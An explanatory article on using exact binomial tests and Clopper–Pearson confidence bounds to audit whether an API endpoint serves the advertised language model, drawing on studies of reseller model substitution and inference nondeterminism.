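# Exact Binomial Tests for Whether Two Language Models Behave Differently on a Fixed Set of Prompts

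## The question and the statistics it needs

Most users of a large language model send their prompts to an endpoint, an internet address behind which someone else's computers run the model. The text they get back doesn't reliably show which model produced it. An auditor who wants to know whether two endpoints behave alike can send both the same fixed prompts, count the prompts on which the answers disagree, and use an exact binomial test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a count that high.

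A customer who pays a reseller for GPT-5 may suspect that a cheaper model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints at three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. Eleven of the endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the three resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Resellers have a financial motive to substitute models. *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an audit designed for such customers, studied 16 endpoints with prices from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reseller who replaces the most expensive of these with the cheapest cuts the cost of input by a factor of 100.

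An engineer who has compressed a model can use the same test to check the compressed copy against the original. A researcher can use it to check whether a provider has silently changed the model behind an endpoint. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this problem as a comparison between the endpoint's current and earlier behavior.

A *probe* is a fixed prompt and a rule for reading and comparing answers to it. The *reference* is the model or endpoint whose recorded answers are the standard, and the *suspect* is the one compared with it. A *mismatch* is a valid answer that differs from the reference's recorded answer under the probe's rule.

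### Why one different answer proves little

Two endpoints that answer a question differently may still be running the same model, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Language models usually pick each next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt should always give the same text.

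In practice, a model at temperature zero often doesn't give the same output each time, for reasons that include how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking an open Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated exactly at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Those figures count any change of wording, so they probably overstate how often a short factual answer would change.

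Short answers do change between runs, though. Zhang and colleagues put one multiple-choice legal question to DeepSeek-Chat three times through its official endpoint. It chose option 0 on the first run and option 3 on the next two. The three resellers' versions also started with option 0, after which one switched to option 3, one to option 1 and one to option 4. An auditor who treated any difference in answers as evidence of a different model would have wrongly flagged the official endpoint after its second run, but would have found no difference among the four endpoints by comparing only their first runs.

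So the useful question is how many total mismatches from the suspect are too many, given how often the reference disagrees with its own recorded answers.

### Twenty probes

Suppose an auditor has 20 probes and assumes that the reference, if asked again, would differ from its recorded answer with probability 0.2 on each probe. This value keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is high. On probes screened for stability, Fang and colleagues measured self-disagreement between 1.3% and 16.2%, depending on the model. The auditor sends the 20 probes to the suspect and counts eight mismatches. An honest endpoint would produce four on average, so the auditor needs to know whether eight is too many.

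Treat each probe as a *Bernoulli trial*, an event with two possible outcomes, here match and mismatch, and a fixed probability p of a mismatch. That p is the *mismatch rate*. If the n trials are independent and share the same p, the total number of mismatches X follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor pᵏ is the probability that k particular probes all give mismatches, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability that the remaining n − k all give matches. C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose the k mismatching probes from the n.

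The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim the auditor keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here, it is that the suspect's mismatch rate is at most 0.2, the rate at which the reference disagrees with itself. The *alternative hypothesis* is that the suspect's rate is above 0.2. Both are one-sided because the customer has no reason to complain about a suspect that agrees with the reference unusually often.

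There are C(20, 8) = 125,970 ways to choose which eight of the 20 probes mismatch. Eight mismatches at probability 0.2 each contribute a factor of 0.2⁸ = 0.00000256, and twelve matches at 0.8 each contribute 0.8¹² ≈ 0.0687. The product of these three numbers, about 0.022, is the probability of exactly eight mismatches. The auditor needs the probability of eight or more, because with enough probes every individual count becomes improbable, including the most likely one. So the auditor repeats the calculation for each count from nine to 20 and adds up all the probabilities.

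| Mismatches out of 20 | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.109 | 0.196 |
| 7 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 9 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The right-hand column gives the one-sided *p-value*, which is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the null rate of 0.2 and the rest of the model hold. For eight mismatches it is about 0.032. The null hypothesis also allows rates below 0.2, but high counts are even less likely at those rates, so calculating at 0.2 gives the largest p-value, the one most favorable to the suspect.

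To turn a p-value into a decision, the auditor needs a cut-off, called the *significance level* or alpha, which is often 0.05. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that alpha is part of a study's design and must be set before the data are collected, while the p-value is calculated from the data. At alpha = 0.05, the smallest number of mismatches that leads the auditor to reject the null hypothesis, called the *critical count*, is eight.

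### Two ways to be wrong

A *false positive* occurs when the auditor rejects even though the suspect was honest. With a critical count of eight and a true mismatch rate of 0.2, the false-positive rate is 3.2%. This is below the nominal 5% because mismatches come in whole numbers, and lowering the critical count to seven would raise the false-positive rate to 8.7%.

A *false negative* occurs when the suspect has a higher mismatch rate but the auditor fails to reject. Alpha doesn't limit how often this happens, which depends on how different the suspect is. The test's *power* is the probability of rejecting at a given higher rate, and with 20 probes it is modest. The power is about 0.87 against a suspect with a true mismatch rate of 0.5. At a true rate of 0.3 it is about 0.23, so the auditor would miss that suspect more than three times in four.

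Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance when they built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The test by Gao and colleagues, which compares whole distributions of text instead of counting mismatches, wrongly flagged the advertised model 4.67% of the time and passed substitutes 18.67% of the time. The false-positive rate is close to the test's 5% target, but no target had been set for the rate of missed substitutes.

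People often misread a p-value of 0.032 as a 3.2% chance that the reseller is honest. Wasserstein and Lazar explain in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, that a p-value describes data under a hypothesis and does not give the probability of the hypothesis itself. The p-value and that probability can differ widely. If 90 of 100 endpoints are honest with a mismatch rate of 0.2, and the other ten are substitutes with a rate of 0.5, the 20-probe test would on average flag about three honest endpoints and nearly nine substitutes. Roughly a quarter of the flagged endpoints would be honest, although every one of them had a p-value of 0.032 or less.

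The opposite error is to treat a failure to reject as proof that the endpoint is genuine. Seven mismatches out of 20 give a p-value of 0.087, but a suspect with a true mismatch rate of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily produce that count.

### Where the null rate comes from

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the reference's own mismatch rate is 0.2. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this rate, and an estimate from few probes is imprecise. Suppose the auditor reran the reference once on the same 20 probes and saw four mismatches, an observed rate of 0.2. A true rate of 0.3 would produce four or fewer mismatches about 24% of the time, and even a true rate of 0.4 would do so about 5% of the time.

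An upper *confidence bound* is the highest true rate at which the observed count would not be implausibly low. For four mismatches in 20, the 95% upper bound is about 0.40, because at that rate the probability of four or fewer mismatches is 0.05. If many auditors ran such self-tests and the binomial model held, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being at or below this particular bound. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers still commonly overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

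Using the bound changes the verdict. If the auditor, to be cautious, tests the suspect against a null rate of 0.40, eight mismatches out of 20 is exactly the expected number, and the p-value rises from 0.032 to about 0.58. The same answers are no longer evidence against the reseller. Much of the design of a real audit, including the use of a 99% bound as the null rate in KBF, involves balancing protection for honest resellers against the ability to catch dishonest ones.

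### What "exact" means

The test is called *exact* because it computes the p-value by adding up terms of the binomial distribution itself. An older shortcut replaces the binomial with a normal curve of the same mean and spread, which saves labour and works well when counts are large. With 20 probes, however, the shortcut can change the decision. For seven mismatches at a null rate of 0.2, the binomial sum gives a p-value of 0.087, but the plain normal approximation gives about 0.047 and so rejects the null hypothesis at alpha = 0.05. A standard adjustment called the continuity correction raises the approximation to about 0.081, which removes most of the error, but a computer finishes the exact sum instantly, so there is little reason to approximate.

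Even an exact binomial test assumes that the probes are independent and share a common mismatch rate, and an endpoint's answers may not meet those assumptions. Fang and colleagues send their probes in batches of ten and acknowledge that independence is a modelling assumption, since a shared request can affect several answers together. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small one does not show which assumption failed. A p-value of 0.032 might come from a substitute model or from a batch of answers that went wrong together.

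### Different, better, or made of other weights

A rejection supports only the conclusion that the suspect differs from the reference on these probes by more than the null rate allows. Gao and colleagues object to audits that use short answers at temperature zero because such audits check only each model's most probable output, on a small part of what users ask. Two models could give the same answers to 20 factual questions and still write quite different essays.

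Whether one model is *better* is a separate matter. Picture two models that each answer ten of 20 two-option questions correctly, but opposite tens. Their scores are equal and they mismatch on all 20. Something milder turned up at one of the resellers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, where the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%, close enough that a customer checking accuracy might notice nothing. (On competition mathematics the gap was wider, 14.44% against 3.33%.)

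KBF goes further and deliberately ignores correctness. If the reference model consistently gives the same wrong boiling point for an obscure compound, that value is recorded as the answer, and a suspect model that gives the correct one is counted as a mismatch. Fang and colleagues also ran 85 pairings in which the served model cost more than the advertised one, and their test flagged 72 of them. A flagged customer may therefore have received a more expensive model than the one advertised.

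The test also doesn't settle whether two endpoints run the same *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fang and colleagues tested nine backends serving compressed versions of two models, whose weights differ from the originals, and none mismatched often enough to be rejected. The test can also reject a model with identical weights. When they told Kimi-K2-0905 to give approximate answers, its mismatch rate reached 20% and the test rejected it as a match for itself. When they retested GLM-5 about six months after recording its answers, its mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. Something behind that endpoint had changed, but a mismatch count cannot distinguish new weights from a new way of serving the old ones. Zhang and colleagues sensibly report evidence of substitution only where a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they treat the match as supporting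 evidence, not proof.

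## From two sets of answers to a count of mismatches

The binomial calculation uses only the number of mismatches and the number of scored probes. Before running it, the auditor decides which questions to ask, how to read the replies and which differences to ignore, and each decision affects the number of mismatches.

One of Fang and colleagues' probes for GPT-5.4 is a sentence with a blank: "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C." GPT-5.4's recorded answer is 126. To audit an endpoint sold as GPT-5.4, the auditor sends this sentence in a batch with up to nine other boiling-point probes and asks for numbered answers. A program uses the numbering to pair each answer with its probe, even if the endpoint skips a line or adds commentary, and extracts the value. If the pairing is unclear, the auditor sends the request again.

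The program then checks that the answer is valid, which for a boiling point means between −300 and 600 °C. This range includes some temperatures below absolute zero. The program compares a valid answer with 126 °C and scores it 0 (a match) if the difference is at most 3 °C, or 1 (a mismatch) if it is larger. The mismatch count k is the sum of these scores, and n is the number of valid answers.

### How close is close enough

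KBF draws its probes from 15 subject areas, each with its own range and comparison rule. Five of them show the variety:

| Subject | Valid range | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling point | −300 to 600 °C | Within 3 °C |
| Astronomy | 0 to 10¹⁵ | Within 5% |
| Chromosome count | 1 to 2,000 | Exactly equal |
| Programming release year | 1950 to 2030 | Exactly equal |
| Drug half-life | 0.01 to 5,000 | Within 10% |

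A chromosome count is a whole number, so a model that changes its answer from 46 to 48 has stated a different fact. Boiling points are measurements, so a reference model that answers 126 °C once and 125 °C the next time has given nearly the same answer. An exact rule would count those two answers as a mismatch. A 10 °C rule would not, but it would also match them to a different model's answer of 118 °C. Any two answers that match under a tight tolerance also match under a looser one, so loosening the rule can lower the self-mismatch rate and the mismatch rate between models but can't raise either. The auditor wants a tolerance that removes most self-mismatches and keeps most mismatches between models.

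The rule for deciding whether two answers match can greatly change the number of mismatches. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, now old, ten times each at temperature zero. On questions about whether a described path ends where it started, GPT-4o produced identical text in all ten runs for only 46.0% of questions, but the same final answer for 99.6%. An auditor who compared raw text would have concluded that GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent on most of these questions. On college mathematics, however, comparing only final answers raised agreement from 0% to just 50%, because the final answer itself varied between runs on the other half of the questions.

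For free text, an auditor can ask a second language model whether two answers mean the same thing. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the text of repeated outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but such a judge found different meanings less than 1% of the time. The judge can make mistakes, however. KBF's standard probes ask for numbers, so they don't need a judge. In a variant with conversational questions, Fang and colleagues used a small model to extract the number, turning the reply "about 79–80 °C" into 79.5.

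### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the answer

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,230 each time. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

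A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its chips divide up and order the sums. Batch size depends on the load from other customers, which varies and which the auditor can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines showed that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same results, so the main cause of the variation isn't parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. When the company switched to routines that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of its answers about Richard Feynman were identical. The fixed order slowed a test job of 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimization.

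Rounding differences are tiny and change the output only when the model's two leading candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked 32,640 token choices by a small Qwen model. Running the same text alone twice changed none of them. Running it in a batch of 32 changed 62 (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of choices with the narrowest gap between the two leading candidates. In a separate comparison of number formats, batching changed no choices in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in one 16-bit format and 320 in a coarser one. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of token choices across five models.

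At those rates, a three-token answer would change roughly 1% to 4% of the time. This is only a rough guide for an audit, because obscure facts probably produce more near-ties than ordinary text does. Still, it suggests that short answers are a sensible choice, and Atil and colleagues also found that a model's repeated outputs matched more often when they were shorter.

Hardware and software add to the variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions at temperature zero, then repeated the run in ways that should in theory make no difference. They counted how many questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

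| Change from the first run | Questions whose score changed |
|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.31% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% |
| Older GPUs (A100 instead of H100) | 2.73% |
| Different serving software | 2.76% |

These figures leave out questions where the model switched from one wrong answer to another, so the answers themselves changed at least this often.

Suppose an auditor rejected any endpoint that produced even one mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest self-mismatch rate of the 16 models in KBF's main experiment, 1.3% on 224 probes. At that rate, an honest endpoint would produce at least one mismatch with probability 1 − 0.987²²⁴, or about 95%. Even with only 20 probes, the auditor would reject 23% of honest endpoints.

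Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no principled null hypothesis about changed scores, since harmless changes in serving also produce them. This is a fair objection to fixed cut-offs. In their own table, the rate of harmless score changes doubles when the serving software changes, so no single percentage could separate harmless from harmful everywhere. Measuring the reference's own rate only partly answers the objection, because that rate describes the reference as its provider serves it, and an honest reseller with other hardware might have a somewhat higher rate.

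### Facts that one model repeats and others don't

Easy questions produce a low self-mismatch rate, but they rarely distinguish the reference from other models. For example, the reference would give 100 as the boiling point of water every time, but so would nearly every other model. KBF therefore uses facts near the reference's *knowledge boundary*, the region between facts it recalls reliably and facts it can only guess.

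Fang and colleagues tested this idea by collecting three kinds of probe for each of four reference models and running all four models on every set. On common facts, the other models matched the reference's recorded answers 78.43% to 95.58% of the time, so these probes did little to tell the models apart. On facts too obscure for the reference, even the reference matched its own recorded answers only 38.57% to 45.11% of the time. Boundary facts, which fall between common and obscure, worked much better. The references matched 83.86% to 93.15% of their recorded answers, while other models matched 43.91% to 79.48%, and in all 12 pairings the other model matched fewer than the reference did.

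KBF keeps recorded answers that are wrong, and these may even be better evidence than correct ones. Two models can agree on a correct boiling point because both learned it from the same handbooks, but independently trained models are less likely to give the same wrong answer, since there are many possible wrong answers.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply an extreme form of this reasoning to test whether one model descends from another. Their method discards every multiple-choice question that the source model answers correctly, then favors questions on which the source's answer is stable and unrelated models rarely give the same one. With 40 randomly chosen questions, a model derived from the source matched it on 32 and an unrelated model on 21, a gap of 11. With 40 selected questions, the derived model matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, a gap of 29.

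### The two filters

KBF prompts the reference model to propose boundary facts, such as the boiling points of obscure compounds. The prompt includes a short list of names already used so that the model doesn't repeat them. Two filters then remove some of the candidates.

The *stability filter* asks the reference each candidate question three times, once at temperature zero and twice at 0.7. It keeps the candidate only if all three answers are valid and agree under the comparison rule. The *contrast filter* asks a small model, by default Qwen3.5-9B, the same question and drops the candidate if the small model gives the reference's answer. The contrast filter runs after the first reference answer, to avoid querying the reference again on candidates that the contrast filter would drop.

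KBF needs specialist topics because fewer common facts pass both filters. When Fang and colleagues asked for common facts, around 70% of the valid candidates passed the stability filter but failed the contrast filter, because Qwen also answered them correctly. From the same 60 rounds of proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 yielded 351 usable probes on specialist topics and 137 on common facts. Removing either filter makes a 200-probe audit miss more substitutes for some pairs of models.

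As a side effect, the contrast filter tends to keep slips, because the small model will probably disagree with the reference's first answer if that answer is a slip. Consistent with this, the references became slightly more stable when Fang and colleagues removed the contrast filter. The stability filter catches many of the slips, so the two filters are more useful together than apart. The auditor leaves the contrast filter out for some references because it can remove too many candidates and makes little sense for a budget model that is no more knowledgeable than Qwen.

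### Why the self-test needs new answers

Once a probe passes the stability filter, the auditor has three matching answers from the reference. These answers cannot serve as the self-test, because they would give every model a self-mismatch rate of zero.

That zero can be misleading. Suppose half the candidates are firm, with a 1% chance on each query that the reference departs from its usual answer, and half are shaky, with a 30% chance. A firm candidate gives its usual answer three times running with probability 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, and a shaky one with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, so about a quarter of the surviving probes are shaky. These still have a 30% chance of a different answer when the auditor queries the reference again, which brings the expected mismatch rate across all surviving probes to about 8.6%. On 200 probes, an honest endpoint would produce around 17 mismatches, even though the same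 probes showed none during screening.

In practice, screening is a harder test for a probe than the audit, because two of KBF's three screening queries use a higher temperature. Even so, the references in the four-model experiment failed to repeat 7% to 16% of their answers on fresh queries, using boundary probes that had all passed screening.

Fang and colleagues therefore freeze the probe set first and then query the reference once more, at temperature zero and with the same settings as the audit. Only these new answers count toward the self-mismatch rate. The auditor must not then delete the probes that failed, because that would restart the selection and require another set of fresh answers.

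Each new probe set needs its own self-test too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a self-mismatch rate of 1.3% on its 224 probes from the first experiment and 6.4% on 436 new probes in September 2026, through the same provider. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 1.6% to 7.7%. The served models may have changed, or the new probes may have been less stable. Either way, the old rate would have been the wrong standard for the new set.

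### Answers that can't be scored

Some replies contain no usable answer. The endpoint may return a refusal, an "I don't know", text the program can't read, or a number outside the valid range. KBF retries when a batch has widespread formatting problems, then drops any replies that are still invalid from both the mismatch count and the number of scored probes.

Not counting garbled answers as mismatches keeps formatting errors from making an endpoint look as if it serves the wrong model. If a reseller's software garbles two batches of ten answers in a 200-probe audit, counting them as mismatches would add ten percentage points to the mismatch rate, even though the endpoint may be serving exactly the model advertised.

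But dropping invalid answers can also hide a real difference, because a weaker model is most likely to decline the questions it would have gotten wrong. Suppose a substitute answers 120 of 200 probes, mismatches on eight of them, and answers "I don't know" to the other 80. With the invalid answers dropped, its mismatch rate is 8/120, or 6.7%, a rate many honest endpoints would also have. With them counted as mismatches, it is 88/200, or 44%. If the reference answered all 200, the 80 missing answers are a difference in behavior that KBF's count leaves out. A dishonest reseller could exploit the rule by blocking replies to questions that look like probes.

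Zhang, Safronov and Martin use the other convention and count invalid answers as mismatches. They reduce the danger to honest models by first choosing, for each model, a prompt format that reliably produces readable answers. Fang and colleagues also count invalid answers as mismatches when they measure agreement in most of their filter experiments, so those agreement rates aren't directly comparable with the mismatch rates from their audits.

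The self-test has to use whichever convention the auditor picks, or the null bound will apply to a different quantity from the suspect's count. The auditor can also easily report the number of invalid answers from each endpoint. In one retest of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only one answer out of 210 was unreadable, so the convention hardly matters there. But if a suspect leaves 80 of 200 probes unanswered and the reference leaves one, a verdict based only on the valid answers has little value.

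### This probe set, or questions in general?

A mismatch rate can describe a fixed set of probes or a wider population of questions. On a fixed set, the only chance comes from the models, which might answer differently if the auditor asked again. To generalize to the wider population, the auditor must also account for chance in which questions were drawn.

Suppose a substitute disagrees with the reference on 90 of 200 probes. Sending the same 200 probes again would probably change the count by only a few, since most answers repeat at temperature zero. Drawing 200 new probes at random from the same large pool would typically change it by about seven in either direction.

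NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, which needs wider confidence intervals. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population. Kübler and colleagues take the population view and treat each benchmark question as an independent draw from one distribution, though they acknowledge that people may have picked the questions by hand.

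KBF's probes can't support the population view, because they were selected for being unusual. The set also depends on the contrast model. When Fang and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-9B with Microsoft's Phi-4, only 49% to 59% of all the probes in the two sets appeared in both. The *Stemma* experiment shows how far selection can shift the result, since the same unrelated pair of models disagreed on 19 of 40 random questions and on 30 of 40 selected ones. If a customer's endpoint mismatches on 45% of KBF probes, the share of their ordinary questions that would get a different answer is probably much lower.

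Selecting the probes doesn't invalidate the narrower comparison of whether the suspect behaves like the reference on them. The reference answers the same unusual probes in its self-test, so selection doesn't put an honest endpoint at a disadvantage. The auditor can search for the probes most likely to expose a substitute, as long as the search ends before the self-test begins and doesn't use the suspect's answers.

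The exact wording of each prompt is part of the fixed set. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great. It answered yes about 87% of the time, and about 95% of the time when the name was written "R.A. Fisher". One of their captions also gives the second question a slightly different ending, so the periods may not explain the whole change. With 168,700 answers to each version, a standard test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that the two rates were equal, although only one model was involved. An auditor who changed the punctuation between the self-test and the audit could produce mismatches in the same way. When Fang and colleagues rewrote their probes as direct questions or casual requests, they collected new reference answers and ran a new self-test for each format.

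## Exact confidence bounds for a mismatch rate

In a self-test, the auditor counts k mismatches among n scored probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 3 mismatches among 224 scored probes in KBF's first experiment, an observed rate of 1.3%. Fang and colleagues use k and n to compute a 99% upper confidence bound on the mismatch rate, using the method C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

### Turning the test around

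The test of a suspect starts from a rate and asks which counts are too high for it. The Clopper–Pearson method starts from a count and asks which rates are too high for it. For three mismatches in 224, the auditor tries one rate after another and calculates the probability of a count this low:

| True mismatch rate | Probability of three or fewer mismatches in 224 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34% |
| 3% | 9.4% |
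| 4% | 2.0% |
| 4.41% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% |

At a confidence level γ of 99%, the auditor rules out every rate at which this probability is below 1 − γ, or 1%. The upper bound is the highest remaining rate, here about 4.4%, which is more than three times the observed share.

Statisticians call this *inverting* a test, because it amounts to testing every possible rate and keeping those that the data don't reject. In general, the bound p_U is the value of p that solves

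P(X ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − γ

When k is less than n, the sum falls continuously from 1 to 0 as p rises, so there is exactly one solution. When every probe mismatches (k = n), the sum is 1 for every p, so the data don't rule out any mismatch rate and the bound is 100%.

Nobody has to search for the solution by hand. Imagine drawing n random numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and calling each number below p a mismatch. The count of mismatches is then binomial with rate p. There are at least k + 1 mismatches exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is below p, and that number follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The bound is the point that this number falls below with probability γ:

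p_U = Beta⁻¹(γ; k + 1, n − k)

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the same form. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.99, 4, 221) returns 0.0441 for the Claude self-test.

### Self-tests with no mismatches

If the reference repeats every recorded answer, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 1 − γ gives a bound that needs only a pocket calculator:

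p_U = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

| Probes, all matching | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |

A self-test with no mismatches on 20 probes is compatible with a model that changes one answer in five. The auditor needs 459 probes without a mismatch to get the 99% upper bound on the mismatch rate below 1%.

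The bounds in the 95% column are close to 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At 99% confidence the constant is 4.6 instead of 3. The approximation overestimates the bound for small n, giving 15% instead of 13.9% for 20 probes.

Zero counts are common in work on language models. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, counted how often a model gave a firm answer that the evidence it had seen didn't support, even though it could have looked up the missing fact. Google's Gemma 4 did this in 0 of 512 responses. The exact 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.58%, and the rule of three gives 0.59%.

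### One-sided and two-sided levels

An auditor who worries only that the self-mismatch rate is higher than it looks needs a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 1% risk of error on that side. A two-sided 99% interval usually allows 0.5% for each limit. For three mismatches in 224, the one-sided 99% upper bound is 4.4%. The upper limit of the two-sided 99% interval is 4.8%, which is a 99.5% bound when used alone. The upper limit of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is 3.9%, which is a 97.5% bound.

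This mistake is easy to make because statistical software often returns a two-sided interval by default. To get a one-sided upper bound at level γ, the auditor requests an equal-tailed interval at level 2γ − 1 and keeps its upper end. For a 99% bound, the auditor requests a 98% interval.

Readers can make the same mistake with published figures. Bronder found unsupported answers in 33 of 512 responses from Qwen3-32B and reports exact 95% bounds of 4.75% and 8.52%. According to the table's caption, each bound is one-sided, so together they form a 90% interval, since the true rate can lie outside on either side. A reader who skipped the caption would mistake this for the 95% interval, which is wider, at about 4.5% to 8.9%.

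### What the confidence level guarantees

The *coverage* of a method is the probability that its bound is at or above the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound has coverage of at least γ whatever the true rate is. The bound is below the true rate only when the self-test produces a count so small that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that small or smaller is below 1 − γ. The total probability of all such counts is therefore also below 1 − γ.

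Actual coverage is usually higher than γ because the number of mismatches is a whole number, so the bound can take only n + 1 values. With 20 probes, the lowest possible 95% bound is 13.9%, for no mismatches, and the next is 21.6%, for one. If the true rate is 13%, every possible bound is above it and coverage is 100%. At 14%, a self-test with no mismatches gives a bound that is too low. This happens 4.9% of the time, so coverage is 95.1%. At 20%, it happens only 1.2% of the time, so coverage is 98.8%. Just above 21.6%, self-tests with one mismatch also give a bound that is too low, and coverage drops back to 95%.

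A graph of coverage against the true rate therefore has a sawtooth shape. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, averaged the coverage of 95% upper bounds over all true rates above the lowest possible bound. The average for Clopper–Pearson was 97.1% with 20 observations and 96.6% with 50.

The excess can be larger for very stable models. With 224 probes, even a self-test with no mismatches gives a 99% upper bound of 2.0%. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's true self-mismatch rate on its probes is the observed 1.3%, the bound always exceeds it, so coverage is 100%.

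No method can keep the guarantee and give a smaller one-sided upper bound than Clopper–Pearson for any count, as long as more mismatches never lead to a smaller bound and the method adds no randomness of its own. Suppose a method gave an upper bound of 4.0% for three mismatches in 224, and the true rate was 4.2%. The method would be wrong whenever the count was three or fewer. That would happen more than 1% of the time, because 4.2% is below the Clopper–Pearson bound for three mismatches. The same argument works for any other count.

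### Bounds that give up the guarantee

Many statisticians prefer methods whose coverage is close to the stated level, even if it sometimes falls below. The table shows one-sided 99% bounds from the main methods of this kind for two self-tests. In the formulas, p̂ is the observed share k/n, and z is 2.326, the 99th percentile of the standard normal distribution.

| Method | Upper bound | 3 in 224 | 0 in 50 |
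|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | Beta⁻¹(γ; k + 1, n − k) | 4.41% | 8.80% |
| Mid-P | the p at which P(X < k) + ½P(X = k) = 1 − γ | 4.15% | 7.53% |
| Jeffreys | Beta⁻¹(γ; k + ½, n − k + ½) | 4.06% | 6.39% |
| Wilson | [k + z²/2 + z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²) | 4.59% | 9.77% |
| Agresti–Coull | p̃ + z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ), with ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (k + z²/2)/ñ | 4.88% | 11.62% |
| Wald | p̂ + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) | 3.13% | 0% |

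The Wald bound is the normal approximation taught in introductory courses. When the mismatch count is zero, it gives an upper bound of zero, which is wrong because 50 matching answers don't prove that the true mismatch rate is zero.

Wilson's method also uses a normal curve, but it calculates the spread from the candidate rate instead of the observed share. The Agresti–Coull method is a simpler version of Wilson's. Both give higher upper bounds than Clopper–Pearson here, although they are known for shorter intervals. They move the estimate toward 50%, as if the auditor had seen an extra 2.7 mismatches and 2.7 matches, which matters a lot when the real count is three mismatches. Garthwaite and colleagues found that Wilson's upper bound covers the true rate slightly more often than it should at low rates and far too rarely at rates near 100%. In a two-sided interval, errors at the two ends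 partly cancel, which makes the method look better. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of his comparison because they perform poorly.

When the true mismatch rate is low, the distribution of the mismatch count is skewed, with a long tail toward high counts. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) explains that this skewness makes a good one-sided bound even harder to construct than a good two-sided interval. A method's performance on two-sided intervals is therefore a poor guide for an auditor who needs a one-sided bound.

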